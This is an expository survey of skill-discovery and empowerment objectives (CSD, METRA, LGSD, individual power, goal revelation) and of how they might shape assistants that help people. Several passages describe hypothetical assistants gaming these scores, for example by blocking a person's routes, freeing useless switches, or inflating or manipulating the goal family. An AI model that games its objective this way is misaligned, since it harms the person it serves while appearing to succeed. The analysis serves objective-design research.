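In FetchPush, a simulated robot arm can push an object around a table. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that LSD and DIAYN learned to move the gripper in different directions and ignored the object. Ten centimetres of gripper movement counts as much as ten centimetres of object movement when measured by straight-line distance, and the gripper is easier to move. The 2022 paper had avoided this problem in its test of LSD with the same arm by restricting the method to the object's variables.

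The new method, CSD (Controllability-aware Skill Discovery), gives more weight to changes that the robot rarely makes. Its limit is

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s)),

where s′ is the state after s. A model trained on the robot's recent behaviour predicts the mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s) of the next state. For a single variable with standard deviation σ, the right-hand side is ((s′ − μ)/σ)², the squared number of standard deviations by which the change differs from the prediction. As the robot masters a movement, the movement becomes common and counts for less, so the robot moves on to harder ones.

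With CSD, the arm learned to push the object in different directions without any hint that the object mattered. Park and colleagues tested CSD in six environments and report that it learned more complex skills than earlier methods. CSD's distance measure does not depend on units, which removes one of LSD's weaknesses.

This measure can give unimportant changes a large weight because they are rare. If a pointer usually strays 0.1 millimetres from its predicted position and a boat usually strays one metre, moving the pointer one millimetre off its prediction would count 100, while moving the boat one metre off would count 1. Opening a combination lock on an empty box would also count for a lot because the lock is hard to open, while opening a front door that opens every time would count for little.

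### Steps between states

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measure distance by the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. METRA is the method that filtered out uncontrollable noise in the experiments on empowerment-trained encoders. It maximizes the average of

Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))·z

subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 whenever s′ is one step from s.

Each step changes the encoded state by at most one, so two states k steps apart have codes at most k apart. The number of steps doesn't depend on units or on whether the state is a list of coordinates or an image. The code has only a few dimensions, which encourages the encoder to use them for changes that take many steps. For Ant, this favours encoding the robot's position on the floor over the pose of each leg.

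Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments, usually with eight training runs. In two of the environments, a walking robot's only input was 64-by-64-pixel camera images, which showed where it was because the floors were multicoloured. METRA was the only method that learned to travel in various directions in these two environments. Methods that only searched for new states failed to explore the floor fully even with Ant's 29 state variables, because they could keep finding new combinations of joint angles.

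The METRA paper does not discuss switches, but its constraint also applies to the board of useless switches. If a person flips one switch at a time, two settings that differ in k switches are k steps apart, so the furthest settings on a board with m switches are m steps apart. The table compares a seven-switch board with some other devices, assuming enough time to reach every setting.

| Device | Settings | Information | Steps between the furthest settings |
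|---|---|---|---|
| Door that opens or closes in one step | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Lamp that changes to any of sixteen colours in one step | 16 | 4 bits | 1 |
| Dial with sixteen positions that moves one click per step between two stops | 16 | 4 bits | 15 |
| Board of seven switches | 128 | 7 bits | 7 |

Step distance handles the lamp well, because adding colours would not increase the distance. It handles the dial and the board badly, because it gives both more weight than the door.

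METRA's objective gives the same result in the hall where a person can either enter rooms or flip switches. The simplest code z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the person acts for three steps, starting with all seven switches down. The encoder φ could be the number of raised switches among the first four minus the number raised among the other three, so that each flip changes φ by one. If the person raises three of the first four switches when z = +1 and the other three when z = −1, the score is 3. If the rooms are open and the switches are frozen, every room is one step from the hall, so the score cannot exceed 1.

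With a longer window and a larger board, the gap widens. If the two codes lead to states s₊ and s₋, the average score is

½ (φ(s₊) − φ(s₋)) ≤ m/2,

and the person can reach m/2 with enough time by splitting the board in the same way. Doubling the number of switches therefore doubles the maximum. A log does even better, because it never fills up. In the corridor with locked doors, an encoder could count pushes on one door and subtract pushes on another. After T pushes on the door that matches the code, the score would be T, although no door had opened.

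Step distance can also understate how far outcomes differ. Breaking a vase takes one step, but no number of steps can undo it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that METRA uses the shorter of the distances in the two directions, so the broken vase counts as one step from the intact one. They suggest using a distance that can differ by direction.

Empowerment can itself be interpreted in terms of time, but it measures something different. Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that, when the number of states is finite, empowerment measures how much choosing the right skill reduces the expected number of attempts needed to reach an outcome. With two buttons that each light a different colour, pressing at random takes two attempts on average to get red, while pressing the right button takes one. The reduction is log₂(2/1) = 1 bit. For the sixteen-colour lamp, it is log₂(16/1)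 = 4 bits, even though every colour is one step away.

### Distance between descriptions

Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, use language to decide which differences count. Their method, LGSD, compares two neighbouring states in three stages:

1. A fixed program turns each state into a sentence, and a large language model writes a description from it, following a prompt from the user.
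2. A second network turns each description into a list of numbers, e(s) or e(s′).
3. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The limit on the skill encoder is then

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 − cos(e(s), e(s′)).

If the descriptions are identical, the distance is zero and φ cannot separate the states. In one experiment, Rho and colleagues prompted for the distance between a robot arm and an object until the object moved, and then for how far the object had moved. The arm learned to approach the object and then push it. In another experiment, with four objects, the robot learned to move only the edible ones, a banana and a can of meat. The researchers report that their method produced more diverse skills than five earlier methods.

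A user can therefore remove a cosmetic effect completely by leaving it out of the prompt, even if the effect is large, rare or slow to produce. But the user then has to choose the outcome variable in words, and the effect counts again if the prompt happens to cover it. The size of the distance may also be misleading, because the formula measures how similar two descriptions are. It doesn't guarantee that "the gas is on" and "the gas is off" will be further apart than "the lamp is red" and "the lamp is green".

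### Is information really the problem?

Levy and colleagues argue that earlier methods failed because they estimated information badly, and disagree that maximizing information leads to trivial skills. The discriminator learns only from the robot's current behaviour, so it can badly underestimate the information in a new set of skills. The shortfall is the average difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the discriminator's probabilities and the true ones.

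Suppose Ant has learned sixteen knee angles and then tries walking to sixteen places. The discriminator hasn't been trained on those places, so it identifies the new skills poorly. The reward drops, although a discriminator trained on the new skills would identify them easily, and Ant returns to the knee angles. Levy and colleagues avoid this by giving the discriminator the parameters of the skill set it is evaluating. In their experiments, this produced significantly larger skill sets than the leading alternatives.

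Their argument explains why a robot might stay in place when moving would carry more information. If Ant can tell positions apart to within a fixed distance, a path a hundred times longer has a hundred times as many distinguishable positions, which adds 6.64 bits. An accurate estimate would reward Ant for using these extra positions, unless no codes were left for them. But it would still count the knee angles in full. Sixteen postures in each of sixteen places carry 8 bits, 4 of them from the postures.

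Better estimation cannot solve this, as the theorem about continuous states in *The Geometry of Empowerment* shows. For any number of skills K and any small distance ε, Ji and colleagues construct an environment with K distinguishable skills that all lead to outcomes within ε of the same point. Suppose the reward is smooth, which means that

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

for some constant L. The choice of skill can then change the reward by at most 2Lε, while the information, log₂ K, has no upper limit. If L is one unit of reward per metre, a million skills within a millimetre of a point carry about 20 bits but cannot change the reward by more than 0.002.

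The inequality also shows that a distance helps when a person's wishes vary smoothly with it, because outcomes that are close together then cannot differ much in value. Even so, outcomes that are far apart may be equally good, like two settings of the switch board. Some wishes do not vary smoothly with distance. For example, turning a key slightly further can decide whether a door opens.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, question whether METRA succeeds because of its distance. METRA's software uses a single penalty for all pairs of neighbouring states, so it only enforces the limit on average:

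E ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖² ≤ 1.

After 20 million steps of training with Ant, the average over 10,000 transitions was 0.9884, but individual values varied widely. An encoder could satisfy this limit on the average by changing its output by 10 on one step in a hundred and by 0 on the rest. So in practice METRA does not guarantee that states k steps apart have codes at most k apart.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that METRA's encoder approximately maximizes a lower bound on I(S, S′; Z), the information that a step from s to s′ carries about the code:

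E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z] − E[log E_z′ exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′)],

where z′ is a random code. They built a simpler method, CSF (contrastive successor features), that trains the encoder on this bound directly and does not use a distance. It performed about as well as METRA on most tasks.

This is only a partial point in favour of information. Like METRA, CSF rewards the robot with only the first term of the bound. When Zheng and colleagues included both terms, so that Ant maximized the bound on information itself, Ant failed to discover skills. Performance also collapsed when they replaced φ(s′) − φ(s) with other ways of comparing states. These robots therefore seem to travel because they are rewarded for changing the encoded state steadily in one direction, however the researchers justify that reward.

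None of these experiments tests cosmetic effects directly. The LSD, METRA and CSF papers measure exploration largely by how much floor the robot covers, which assumes that distance is what matters. Most of the later tasks for the walking robots also involve going somewhere. The test environments had no switch board, so a robot that travelled widely would score well even if its objective would have favoured a switch board over travelling.

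Distance does not suit every variable, either. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot in simulation and transferred its skills to a real one. Their approach lets the user divide the state into parts and pick a method for each. They found that METRA worked well for position, which can keep changing, and DIAYN for orientation, which cannot. This gives an operator convenient controls, such as walking while pitching, but the user still has to choose the variables.

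### Scaling up in 2026

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji et al., late 2026) uses skill discovery to maximize potential empowerment in much larger environments. Its method, SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), trains two policies. One learns skills with a modified version of CSF, and SEE uses the information those skills carry to estimate the empowerment at each starting point. The other learns to go where the estimate is high.

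The largest test was in Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. Without any reward from the game, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements in each attempt. The best earlier method of exploring without outside rewards unlocked about 5.5. The agent built shelters and crafted tools. This is strong evidence that maximizing empowerment can produce useful behaviour in a complicated world.

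However, Ji and colleagues chose which outcomes to count. The game represents its state as 1,345 numbers, and they measured empowerment over 12 of them, the contents of the player's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because a skill that lowers the player's health would then count as control. Health matters to the player, but in an information measure, being able to lower it counts as much as being able to raise it.

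In the environments with continuous variables, they also blurred the discriminator's input with random noise, which sets by hand how small a difference it can detect. Trivial differences still caused repeated problems. One version of SEE, which followed the definition of empowerment more closely, did well when the outcome was the position of a ball or some blocks. But when the outcome included all 42 variables of the robot and the ball, it learned tiny movements that carried a lot of information but achieved nothing. A more flexible discriminator made behaviour worse across the environments.

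The Crafter results also show that estimating information can conflict with learning useful behaviour. The agent unlocked far fewer achievements when the reward included both terms of the bound throughout training. It unlocked more than nine with only the first term, but the result was no longer an estimate of empowerment. Ji and colleagues compromised by introducing the second term gradually.

### From a robot's skills to a person's actions

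In skill discovery, a trivial skill does little harm. If Ant learns three useless poses and one good way to walk, a controller trained later on a real task can ignore the poses. The DIAYN, LSD and METRA papers all evaluate skills partly by training such a controller. But an assistant that maximizes a person's score changes her surroundings, and no later stage of training undoes the changes. If it has blocked the rooms to free the switches, she still can't use the rooms, even if she ignores the switches.

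METRA's formula also relies on a skill code, z, which the program gives a robot and trains it to respond to. A person has no such code and acts from her own habits and aims. To apply the formula to her, a designer would have to replace z with something like her action or goal, then reward the assistant when different actions or goals lead to distant outcomes.

With step distance, that reward could encourage an assistant to get in the way. Suppose a person sometimes goes to the kitchen and sometimes to the workshop, which are each one step away in opposite directions. METRA's formula gives these two destinations a score of 1. If the assistant blocks the short routes so that each trip takes ten steps, the encoder can place the rooms ten units from the start. The score then rises to 10, as long as she has time to arrive, even though she reaches the same rooms more slowly. A robot learning to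 walk has less opportunity to raise its score this way, because the floor stays the same size.

A designer could prevent this by measuring all distances before the assistant changes anything. The kitchen would then remain one unit away whatever the assistant blocked. The measure would also reward real help, such as a shortcut that lets the person reach somewhere ten units away in fewer than ten steps. But the switches on the board would be as far apart as before, so the assistant could still gain by freeing them.

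CSD's distance has a different problem. It gives more weight to rare changes, but people often have good reason to avoid the things they rarely do. A model of someone who makes tea every morning would learn that filling the kettle is common and throwing it out of the window is very rare. Throwing the kettle would therefore count for more, and an assistant could raise the score by making the kettle easier to throw. A robot without a task has no such preferences, so a change it rarely makes is usually one it has not yet mastered.

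Language distance is easier to adapt, since the person could write the prompt herself. If she asked only about the doors and the meals, the descriptions would leave out the log and the indicator lights, along with anything important she forgot to mention.

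## Counting attainable goals instead of distinguishable states

A prompt that tells a language model which differences to describe contains a guess about what the person might want. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham base the whole measure on such a guess. A designer lists the goals a person might have, called the goal family, and the score depends on how many of them she could attain. The assistant never tries to find out which goal she currently has, but an outcome that fulfils no goal in the family adds nothing to the score, however reliably she can produce it.

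### From attainment to power

A goal is a set of states. "Be in the kitchen" covers every state in which the person is in the kitchen, whatever the colour of the lamp. For each goal g and state s, attainment is

- C(s, g) = 1 if s already fulfils g,
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is final and does not fulfil g,
- C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise,

where s′ is the next state and γ is a number just below 1. The average, E, assumes that the person acts as she would if she wanted g. Attainment is therefore the probability that she would reach the goal, with a discount for delay. To calculate it, the assistant needs a model of how she would pursue each goal, including the mistakes she would make.

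Suppose a person in a hall wants to get into a workshop whose door sticks half the time. She has time for two tries, and γ is 0.9. Just before the second try, her attainment is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Before the first try, it is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.65.

Heitzig and Potham combine the attainments into a person's individual power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goal family. They recommend setting the exponent ζ to 2. The table shows attainment and power for a family of four goals, and what two kinds of help would add.

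| Goal | At present | Workshop door repaired | Library unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the hall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Be in the kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Be in the workshop | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Be in the library | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Power | 1.16 bits | 1.39 bits | 1.61 bits |

Adding a board of useless switches to the hall, a log of every door she pushes, or a lamp that lights up when she tries a locked door would not change any of these numbers, because no goal involves any of them. When an assistant must choose between freeing seven switches and opening four rooms, freeing the switches now scores 0 bits, since being in the hall is the only goal she can then attain. Opening the rooms scores log₂(1 + 4 × 0.81) = 2.08 bits.

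### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for power from seven axioms. In words:

- Power depends on how attainable the goals are, regardless of which goals they are.
- Making any goal more attainable raises power.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two states does not affect which state gives more power.
- Adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing.
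- A few reliable goals are better than many unreliable ones.
- Delaying every goal equally does not change which of two states gives more power.
- The powers of two situations that do not affect each other add up.

The first four axioms imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal. The axioms about reliability and delay require each term to be proportional to C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1. The last axiom requires the logarithm.

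An exponent ζ above 1 gives extra weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would give 1 bit. The argument for ζ = 2 is based on symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes for certain, and each is a goal, her power is log₂ k. If all k are equally likely whatever she does, her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham interpret the second case as chance having all the power, and argue that its value should be as far below zero as the value for full control is above zero.

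The axioms for attainment are less restrictive and would allow other ways of averaging over the next states. Heitzig and Potham call their choice of the simplest one pragmatic.

### Why a longer menu can score lower

People do not always pick the option that serves their goal, and long menus make mistakes more likely. Suppose a person is twenty times as likely to choose the option she wants as any particular other one. With k options, each fulfilling a different goal, she gets what she wants with probability 20/(20 + k − 1). Her power is then

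I = log₂ k + 2 log₂( 20/(19 + k) ).

The first term grows with the number of options, and the second falls as mistakes become more common.

| Options | Chance of getting the one she wants | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 361 | 5% | 0 bits | 8.50 bits |

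Her power peaks at 19 options, and with 361 options she has no more power than with one. Empowerment keeps rising as options are added because it assumes the best possible use of the channel. In general, her power is greatest when the number of options is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where e^β is how many times more likely she is to choose the option she wants than any particular other one.

In this model, options that serve no goal reduce a person's power. Adding seven such switches to a panel that controls four doors lowers her probability of pressing the right button from 20/23 to 20/30, and her power from 1.60 bits to 0.83 bits. An assistant would therefore have a reason to remove the switches.

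The possibility of mistakes also gives the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation, which it would not have if it maximized channel capacity. In one of the paper's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and answers requests for confirmation wrongly just as often. If she contradicts herself, the procedure starts again. With γ = 0.99, obeying at once gives an attainment of 0.891. Asking once raises this to 0.964, and asking twice gives slightly less, 0.958, because of the extra delay.

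### When every state is a goal

The measure excludes cosmetic effects only if the goal family does. Heitzig and Potham point out that a family can be distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. Suppose the family contains a meal, a workbench, a book and some fresh air, and an assistant can open either the kitchen or the other three rooms. Ignoring discounting, the kitchen scores 0 bits and the other rooms score log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the designer then splits the meal into twelve dishes, the kitchen scores log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits, and the assistant opens the kitchen instead of the other rooms. Listing every goal twice would not change the assistant's choice, since it would add one bit to both options.

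One way to avoid drawing up a family is to make every state a goal of its own, which Heitzig and Potham consider in an appendix. If each state records how the person got there, her power follows from the next states:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ p(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′),

where p(s′) is the probability that she gets to s′ when she tries to. This is easier to calculate, because there is no separate sum over goals. But every difference between states now counts again. In the hall with seven switches and four rooms, freeing the switches for three steps gives the person 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 attainable states, or 9.19 bits if the discount is negligible. Opening the rooms gives her 16, or 4 bits. The assistant would free the switches, just as it would if it maximized empowerment.

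Heitzig and Potham prove that power is at least as high as empowerment for a single choice by a perfectly rational person when every outcome is a goal and ζ = 1. The two measures are equal when there is also no noise.

A hand-written family of goals can also make the switches count again, because one axiom requires power to add across independent situations. Suppose a person can move among four rooms and independently set the board's seven switches, which have 128 possible settings. If the family has a goal for every combination of room and setting, such as "be in the kitchen with switches two and five raised", then with enough time and a negligible discount her power is log₂(4 × 128) = 9 bits, 7 of them from the board. If the family instead has a single goal for the board that every setting fulfils, the board contributes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The same axiom holds in both cases, so whether the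 switches count depends entirely on the family.

### The same problem in economics

Economists who study freedom of choice ran into this problem decades earlier. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because they offer no choice.
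- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three axioms has to rank menus by the number of options, which they called a "naive principle". Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, explains that they saw this as a reason to give up one of the axioms. By the first axiom, a menu with only a train is as good as a menu with only a blue car. By the third, the two menus should stay equal when a red car is added to both. But a choice between a train and a red car seems to offer more freedom than a choice between two cars that differ only in colour.

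Individual power gives the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem if every option is a goal that a person can reliably attain. The axiom that it does not matter which goals are attainable makes the second car count as much as the train.

One possible repair is to give more credit to options that differ more, as skill discovery does with distance, but Van Hees shows that this is difficult. Suppose that when two menus offer equal freedom, a new option adds more to the menu whose nearest option is further from it. Suppose also that a menu that already offers more freedom than another still does after both gain a new option, as long as that option is at least as far from it as from the other. Now compare a menu containing only a one-week holiday with one containing only a four-week holiday. They offer equal freedom, and the designer adds a two-week and a three-week holiday to both.

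| Order of adding | After the first addition | After the second addition |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks, then two | {1, 3} beats {3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4} |
| Two weeks, then three | {2, 4} beats {1, 2} | {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3} |

The final menus are the same in both rows, but the rules rank them in opposite orders. Measuring to the furthest option instead of the nearest also leads to a contradiction.

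Ranking menus only by the distance between their two most different options avoids the contradiction but ignores the options in between. Van Hees objects that, under this ranking, people allowed to express only the most extreme opinions on a left–right scale would have as much freedom of speech as people who could also express moderate ones.

Pattanaik and Xu later suggested grouping similar options and counting the groups, which resembles using an encoder that merges outcomes. Van Hees replies that this ignores how much the groups differ, so a train and a bus would offer as much choice as a train and a glass of wine. Other economists made the ranking depend on preferences, the closest counterpart to a goal family. Van Hees accepts that the value of freedom depends on preferences, but argues that the amount of freedom does not. For an assistant, the value seems more important than the amount,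 since a person gains little from extra options that nobody would want.

### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect attainment to empowerment through goal revelation, the information that events carry about a person's goal. Suppose she has one of N equally likely goals, no history of events fulfils two of them, and none is fulfilled at the start. For a window of a fixed number of steps, they prove that

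floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information her actions generate ≤ empowerment.

Each inequality has a different reason. For the first, imagine an observer who watches events and guesses that the person wanted whatever she attained. If she usually attains her goals, the guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality says how much information such guesses require. With c = 2^I/N, the floor is

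B = c·I + (1 − c) log₂( (N − 2^I)/(N − 1) )

when I is at least zero, and it rises with individual power. For the second inequality, her goal can affect events only through her actions. The third holds because her real behaviour is one of the many behaviours that empowerment maximizes over.

The interface that delivers either of two goals 90% of the time reveals 0.9 bits about which one the person has. With ζ = 1 and no discount, her power is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits, and the floor on the information revealed is 0.53 bits. The floor is lower than the 0.9 bits actually revealed because it allows for failures that look like success at the other goal.

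At the other end of the chain, empowerment can exceed revelation by any amount. Revelation cannot exceed log₂ N, so someone with four possible goals can reveal at most 2 bits, even if a switch board gives her 9 bits of empowerment. Revelation can also be lower than log₂ N because different behaviours may lead to the same events, or different goals may lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals lead a person to do one of two things, watching her can reveal at most one bit. Random exploration, by contrast, adds to the information in her actions without revealing a goal.

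High attainment therefore guarantees a certain amount of revelation, and revelation guarantees at least as much empowerment. Neither guarantee works in reverse.

### The shuffled keyboard

Suppose a typist wants one of 26 letters, all equally likely, and keeps typing from habit after someone shuffles the keys. Each keypress carries as much information as before, but attainment falls because the typist gets the intended letter less often.

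| Layout | Goal revelation per keypress | Letters she can attain | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.70 bits | 26 | 4.70 bits |
| Two keys swapped | 4.70 bits | 24 | 4.58 bits |
| Every key moved | 4.70 bits | 0 | No lower limit |

The table ignores discounting and counts only the letters as goals. With no attainable goal, the sum inside the logarithm is zero, so power falls to minus infinity. (Heitzig and Potham prevent this by requiring every state to fulfil at least one goal, so that power never falls below zero.)

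Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the general result. If an interface's responses are reassigned among the goals, with each response used exactly once, goal revelation stays the same because each response occurs as often as before. Attainment falls to zero for every goal whose response has changed, provided that pursuing one goal never fulfilled another by accident. Even high goal revelation therefore does not show that an interface works.

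The result assumes that the typist does not adapt, and an experiment by Reddy and colleagues shows why this matters. Twelve people used a mouse to move a cursor to targets, while software rotated the direction of the cursor's movement by some angle. The software then learned the angle by maximizing a form of mutual information designed to favour intuitive interfaces. It tended to settle on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which sends the cursor left when the hand moves right. According to Reddy and colleagues, people find the reversed mouse fairly easy to understand and correct for.

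An attainment measure's score for the reversed mouse depends on the model of the user. If the model assumes she moves her hand from habit, the mouse scores very low, but if it assumes she has learned to compensate, the mouse scores almost the same as a normal one. Attainment measures can detect a shuffled interface, but a designer still has to predict how quickly people will learn it.

### What the designer has to assume

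The measures require different assumptions and fail in different ways:

| Measure | What the designer has to supply | When useless switches add to the score | Effect of shuffling the keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Outcome variable | Whenever the outcome variable includes them | None |
| Effective empowerment | Outcome variable and data on the person's behaviour | When she uses them | None if she types as before |
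| Goal revelation | Goal family, how likely each goal is, and a model of how she pursues it | When she uses them in a way that shows her goal | None if she types as before |
| Individual power | Goal family and a model of how she pursues each goal | When their settings are goals | Falls if she types as before |

All four also depend on how the designer describes the world, because a goal is a set of states. If the state does not include whether the gas is on, no goal can depend on it.

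Measuring individual power requires the most input from the designer, including predictions about how people would pursue goals they may not have. Data on real use cannot directly provide these predictions, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a different lower bound on revelation that a designer can compute from logs. The chain of bounds applies to the modelled person, so it holds for the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

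Heitzig and Potham warn that decisions about granularity and about which goals to include could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate goal families and to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. For example, in the case of the long menus, an assistant that believes a person is 400 times as likely to choose the option she wants as any particular other one will offer her 399 options. If the true figure is 20, she will get what she wants less than 5% of the time.

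They also suggest deriving the family from what large language models have learned about states of the world and common human goals. This would save the designer from writing a list by hand, but it would bring back a learned representation. If the model distinguished twelve dishes but only one kind of book, the family might be as uneven as one written by a careless designer.

An assistant could even exploit the family of goals deliberately. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing attainment "can game that choice", and leave the details and a proposed repair to a companion paper. If the assistant updates the family itself, it might add trivially attainable goals, which would raise the score without changing anything for the person. If it learns the family from her behaviour, it might block the rooms, wait until she plays with the switches out of boredom, and record the switch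 settings as things she wants.

Fixing the family of goals in advance would prevent both, but it would leave out anything the designer did not think of. Requiring every state to fulfil some goal gives little protection, because a family with a single goal that every state fulfils would meet the requirement, and an assistant using that family would have no reason to help with anything. A more realistic family might include being in each room but omit being able to hear birds from the window. An assistant could then seal the window without lowering the score, whereas one that maximized empowerment over the full state would have some reason to leave the window working.

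A designer can leave out a real goal or include a useless one, and adding more goals to avoid the first mistake makes the second more likely. Leaving out a real goal seems more dangerous when an assistant has wide influence over someone's home or work, because the person could lose something that nobody listed. Including useless goals matters most where cosmetic effects are plentiful and easy to produce, as they are in software.

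Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the assistant weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updates the weights as it learns about her. Unlikely goals would still count a little, but a thousand goals about switch settings need not outweigh the goal of eating a meal. This would give up the axiom that treats all goals alike and bring back the need to infer what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham have so far analysed their measure only in small theoretical examples, and they call for independent researchers to look for ways it fails.

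## How closely measured information tracks useful control

Information scores have a longer test record than attainment measures. Researchers have compared information scores with how well people type, steer robot arms and land spacecraft, and with how well software agents complete tasks on websites. The scores usually rise and fall with success. But in most of these tests, nearly everything the user could affect mattered to the task, so cosmetic effects could do little to weaken this relationship.

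### People using interfaces

Reddy and colleagues gathered 540,000 time steps of data from four earlier projects in which people used eye gaze or a keyboard to control something on a screen. For each person and interface, they calculated

I(x; (s, s′)) = I(x; s) + I(x; s′ | s),

where x is the user's command, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. The last term is effective empowerment over one step. The term before it is the one they add to favour intuitive interfaces.

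They then compared these scores with the users' success at the task using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.43 across five datasets, and the score predicted success in four of them. When they averaged over users, the interface with the highest score was also the most successful in all five.

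The choice of state variables probably helped:

| Task | Command | Variables in the state | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | Eye gaze | Which of eight buttons the interface pressed | Pressing the right button |
| Flipping a switch with a simulated robot arm | Eye gaze | The arm and the switches | Getting the arm close to the right switch |
| Reaching for a bottle with the same arm | Eye gaze | The arm, the bottles and a door handle | Opening the door if necessary and reaching the right bottle |
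| Lunar Lander (two sets of data) | Arrow keys | The craft's horizontal position | Landing between the flags without crashing |

The variables for the robot arm come from *ASHA* (2022), the project that collected those data, and all of them are relevant to the task. *ASHA* describes states of 48 and 37 numbers, but Reddy and colleagues report 142 and 151, so their states may have included something else.

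The result also depended on when the outcome was measured. In one of the Lunar Lander data sets, the one-step score had a strong negative correlation with success. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, so the commands predicted the craft's next position less well, but they predicted its later positions better because the craft stayed in the air. When Reddy and colleagues used the state at the end of each game instead, the correlation became positive.

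They found this out by looking at the rewards, which a designer would not have for an unknown task. They say the main limit on how widely their method applies is the need to know the right timescale. The 0.43 therefore shows that information can track success when someone has chosen suitable variables and a suitable delay.

A correlation in existing data also doesn't show what happens when software tries to maximize the score. Reddy and colleagues tested this in their 12-person experiment with the rotated cursor. Each person made ten attempts with each of five random angles. In another phase, the software tried up to 30 angles, choosing each new one based on the information scores so far. After less than half an hour of training, people reached the targets faster with the learned angles than with random ones. Across all the people and angles, the score and the cursor's closeness to the target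 had a rank correlation of 0.87.

When the system was learning, participants agreed much more strongly that it improved over time (5.83 on a seven-point scale, against 3.33 for the random angles). They also reported feeling more in control (4.92 against 4.08), but that difference was not significant.

This is better evidence than the earlier data because the software was actively pushing the score up. But it could change only one number, the angle, so it couldn't switch on a light or start a log. The largest interface that Reddy and colleagues trained had eight adjustable numbers and turned hand gestures into engine commands for Lunar Lander. After 200 games, its only user, the paper's first author, could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed.

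### Estimating empowerment from text

Software agents that read and write text need an encoder, since one situation can have countless descriptions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA that estimates an agent's effective empowerment from a record of what it read and did:

1. A pretrained text encoder turns each observation and action into a list of numbers.
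2. A small network shortens each list to 32 numbers.
3. Two more encoders learn to match each moment with a later observation, using the same kind of contrastive loss as ESR.
4. The score is the average difference between how well the later observation matches the moment with the action and without it.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in small grid rooms and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Both are simple enough for empowerment to be calculated directly, by counting how often each action leads to each later state. EELMA's estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values.

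A small language model then reworded the observations. "Agent location: (2, 3)" might become "The agent sits comfortably at location (2, 3)". The table shows the typical error in each state's score, measured against direct counting on the original states.

| Method | Grid rooms | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, original wording | 0.056 bits | 0.158 bits |
| Direct counting, reworded | 0.302 bits | 0.438 bits |
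| EELMA, reworded | 0.048 bits | 0.127 bits |

Direct counting fails because it treats every new sentence as a new state. If no description occurs twice, the program records only one action from each state and cannot compare that action with others.

The result for the Tower of Hanoi is less secure than the table suggests. According to an appendix, rewording cut EELMA's average estimate there from 0.223 bits to 0.025, when the true average was 0.295. An average 0.27 bits too low is inconsistent with a typical error of 0.127, unless the two figures weight the states differently. In the grid rooms, rewording hardly changed the average estimate.

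### Wording that depends on the action

The chain rule explains why an encoder can ignore these paraphrases. Let S be the state and W the wording of its description. Then

I(A; S, W) = I(A; S) + I(A; W | S).

If a program picks the wording without regard to the action, the last term is zero. Merging all the descriptions of a state then loses no information about the action and makes the encoder's matching task easier.

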